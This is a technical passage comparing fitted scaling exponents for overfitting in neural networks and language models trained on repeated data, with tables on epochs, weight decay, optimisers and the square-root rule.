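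Chai and Xiong measured the difference in loss between unseen and seen text for three models with 14, 31 and 59 million parameters, each trained on the same billion tokens. This difference is the closest of their measurements to the generalisation gap. It increased with the number of epochs, and faster for the larger models. It started to widen before the test loss began to rise, so a growing gap does not necessarily mean that further training is harmful. On logarithmic scales, the gap had a correlation of 0.96 with the repetition variable (k − 1)·p/n. The correlation would be the same for any positive power of that variable, so it does not determine the exponent, and they did not fit one to the gap itself.

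### How the exponents compare

| Data and quantity measured | Exponent of p | Exponent of n | Range of p/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| MNIST, overfitting term for lowest loss | 0.11 (0.107 to 0.111) | 0.58 (0.579 to 0.588) | 0.2 to 7 million |
| CIFAR-100, same | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.15) | 1.22 (1.10 to 1.37) | 1.7 to 15,000 |
| Darcy flow, same | 0.00 | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | 10 to 320,000 |
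| TinyStories, same | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.48 (0.46 to 0.51) | 0.0007 to 2,900 |
| FineWeb, penalty in final loss | 1.35 ± 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 4.9 |
| Educational web pages, same | 1.38 ± 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.12 to 4.9 |
| Web pages, excess over fresh data | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.008 to 6.8 |
| Web pages, unseen minus seen text | rises, not fitted | not tested | 0.014 to 0.059 |

The brackets give 95% intervals. For Darcy flow, n counts whole simulations, although each one contains 16,384 values. Counting the values instead would put p/n between about 0.0006 and 20.

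The exponents of p fall into two groups, close to 0 in Bryant and Liu's own experiments and above 1 in the studies of web text. One possible reason is that many of Bryant and Liu's networks had far more parameters than training examples. Such networks can already fit almost any training data, so adding parameters may not make them overfit much more. In the linear calculation, Rademacher complexity similarly stopped growing once p reached n. But the TinyStories models covered the whole range of p/n in the web-text studies, and their exponent was still only 0.03.

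The time at which the researchers measured the loss probably matters more. Chai and Xiong's models with a billion tokens of text show how large the difference can be (losses in bits per byte):

| Parameters | Lowest test loss for any number of epochs | Test loss after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 252 million | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 0.993 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 0.979 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 0.964 | 1.550 |

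Larger models had lower losses when each was trained for its best number of epochs, but higher losses after 32 epochs. Extra parameters therefore appear to do little harm if each model is stopped at the right time, but the harm grows quickly if every model is trained for 32 epochs. Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss, which favours a small exponent for p, whereas *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* used the final loss, which favours a large one. Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in their two-layer networks, where early stopping made the largest network the best.

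### What regularisation changes

Weight decay reduces overfitting but also makes it harder to learn from fresh data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* measures both effects. In this table, P is the constant in the simplest penalty, P·(k − 1)·p/n, and E is the lowest loss that the one-epoch law allows:

| Weight decay | P | E (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
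| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

P fell by a factor of 29 between the weakest and the strongest setting, but changed by only 5% when the text was switched from general to educational web pages. The size of the overfitting penalty can therefore depend far more on the training settings than on the data, although p and n do not include those settings.

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 left the exponent of p almost unchanged, at 1.37, but raised the exponent of n from 0.85 to 1.42. With the stronger weight decay, the penalty was therefore close to a function of p/n again, with an exponent of about 1.4. For the model with 250 million parameters, trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, the fitted penalty fell from 0.135 to about 0.04 nats with the stronger weight decay.

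Varying the repeated data can also help. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on repeated text, splitting it into tokens slightly differently each time. Between 4 and 16 epochs, the test loss rose by 0.054 bits per byte, compared with 0.218 when the tokens stayed the same. But with four epochs or fewer, the random splitting made the models slightly worse.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters too. Chai and Xiong compared Muon and AdamW on a model with about 59 million parameters and a fixed total of 3.2 billion tokens. Going from 4 to 32 epochs multiplied the excess loss by 66 with Muon and by 121 with AdamW. Over the same range, (k − 1)·p/n increased by a factor of 83, so the excess grew roughly as that quantity to the power 0.95 with Muon and 1.09 with AdamW. Each exponent comes from only two points, and the excess with AdamW at four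 epochs was only 0.005 bits per byte, so the difference between the exponents is uncertain.

The number of epochs has no single exponent either. Bryant and Liu's overfitting term omits it because they treat the amount of training separately. In the FineWeb runs, the penalty after k epochs grew like (k − 1)^1.68, so each extra epoch added more to the penalty than the one before.

### Exponents close to one half

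Two results in Chai and Xiong look like square-root rules but are not laws for the gap. The first concerns the best number of epochs, which grew like (n/p)^0.51 for the five larger models trained on a billion tokens. This number balances the benefit of more training against the cost of repetition. Suppose the benefit appears in the loss as a term B/(kn) and the cost as P·k·p/n. Their sum is smallest at

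k = √(B/(P·p)).

The best number of epochs then falls like 1/√p, even though the overfitting penalty is proportional to p. The exponent of 0.51 is also uncertain, since leaving out one model at a time gives values from 0.39 to 0.61.

The second result comes from repeating only part of the training text. The excess loss grew as the 0.53 power of (k − 1)·p/n, where k and n now refer to the repeated part alone. It also depended on how much of the training text was repeated. All the models in this fit had 45 million parameters, so the fit does not show how the loss depends on p.

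The older runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, which used a collection of web text called C4, are a better candidate for the square-root rule. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* fits a penalty with one exponent on p/n to these runs and obtains 0.58, with no stated uncertainty. But separate exponents of 0.80 for p and 0.42 for n fit better.

Bryant and Liu fitted their own formula to runs from the same experiments and found exponents of 0.79 for p (95% interval 0.61 to 1.70) and 0.85 for n (0.69 to 1.61). Unlike in their own experiments, forcing p and n to share an exponent did not make the fit worse. Overfitting in these runs may therefore depend on p/n alone, but both intervals exclude an exponent of 1/2. The data are also noisy in places. For three combinations of model size, data and training length, repeated runs differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats, more than the entire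 penalty of 0.135 nats in the FineWeb example.
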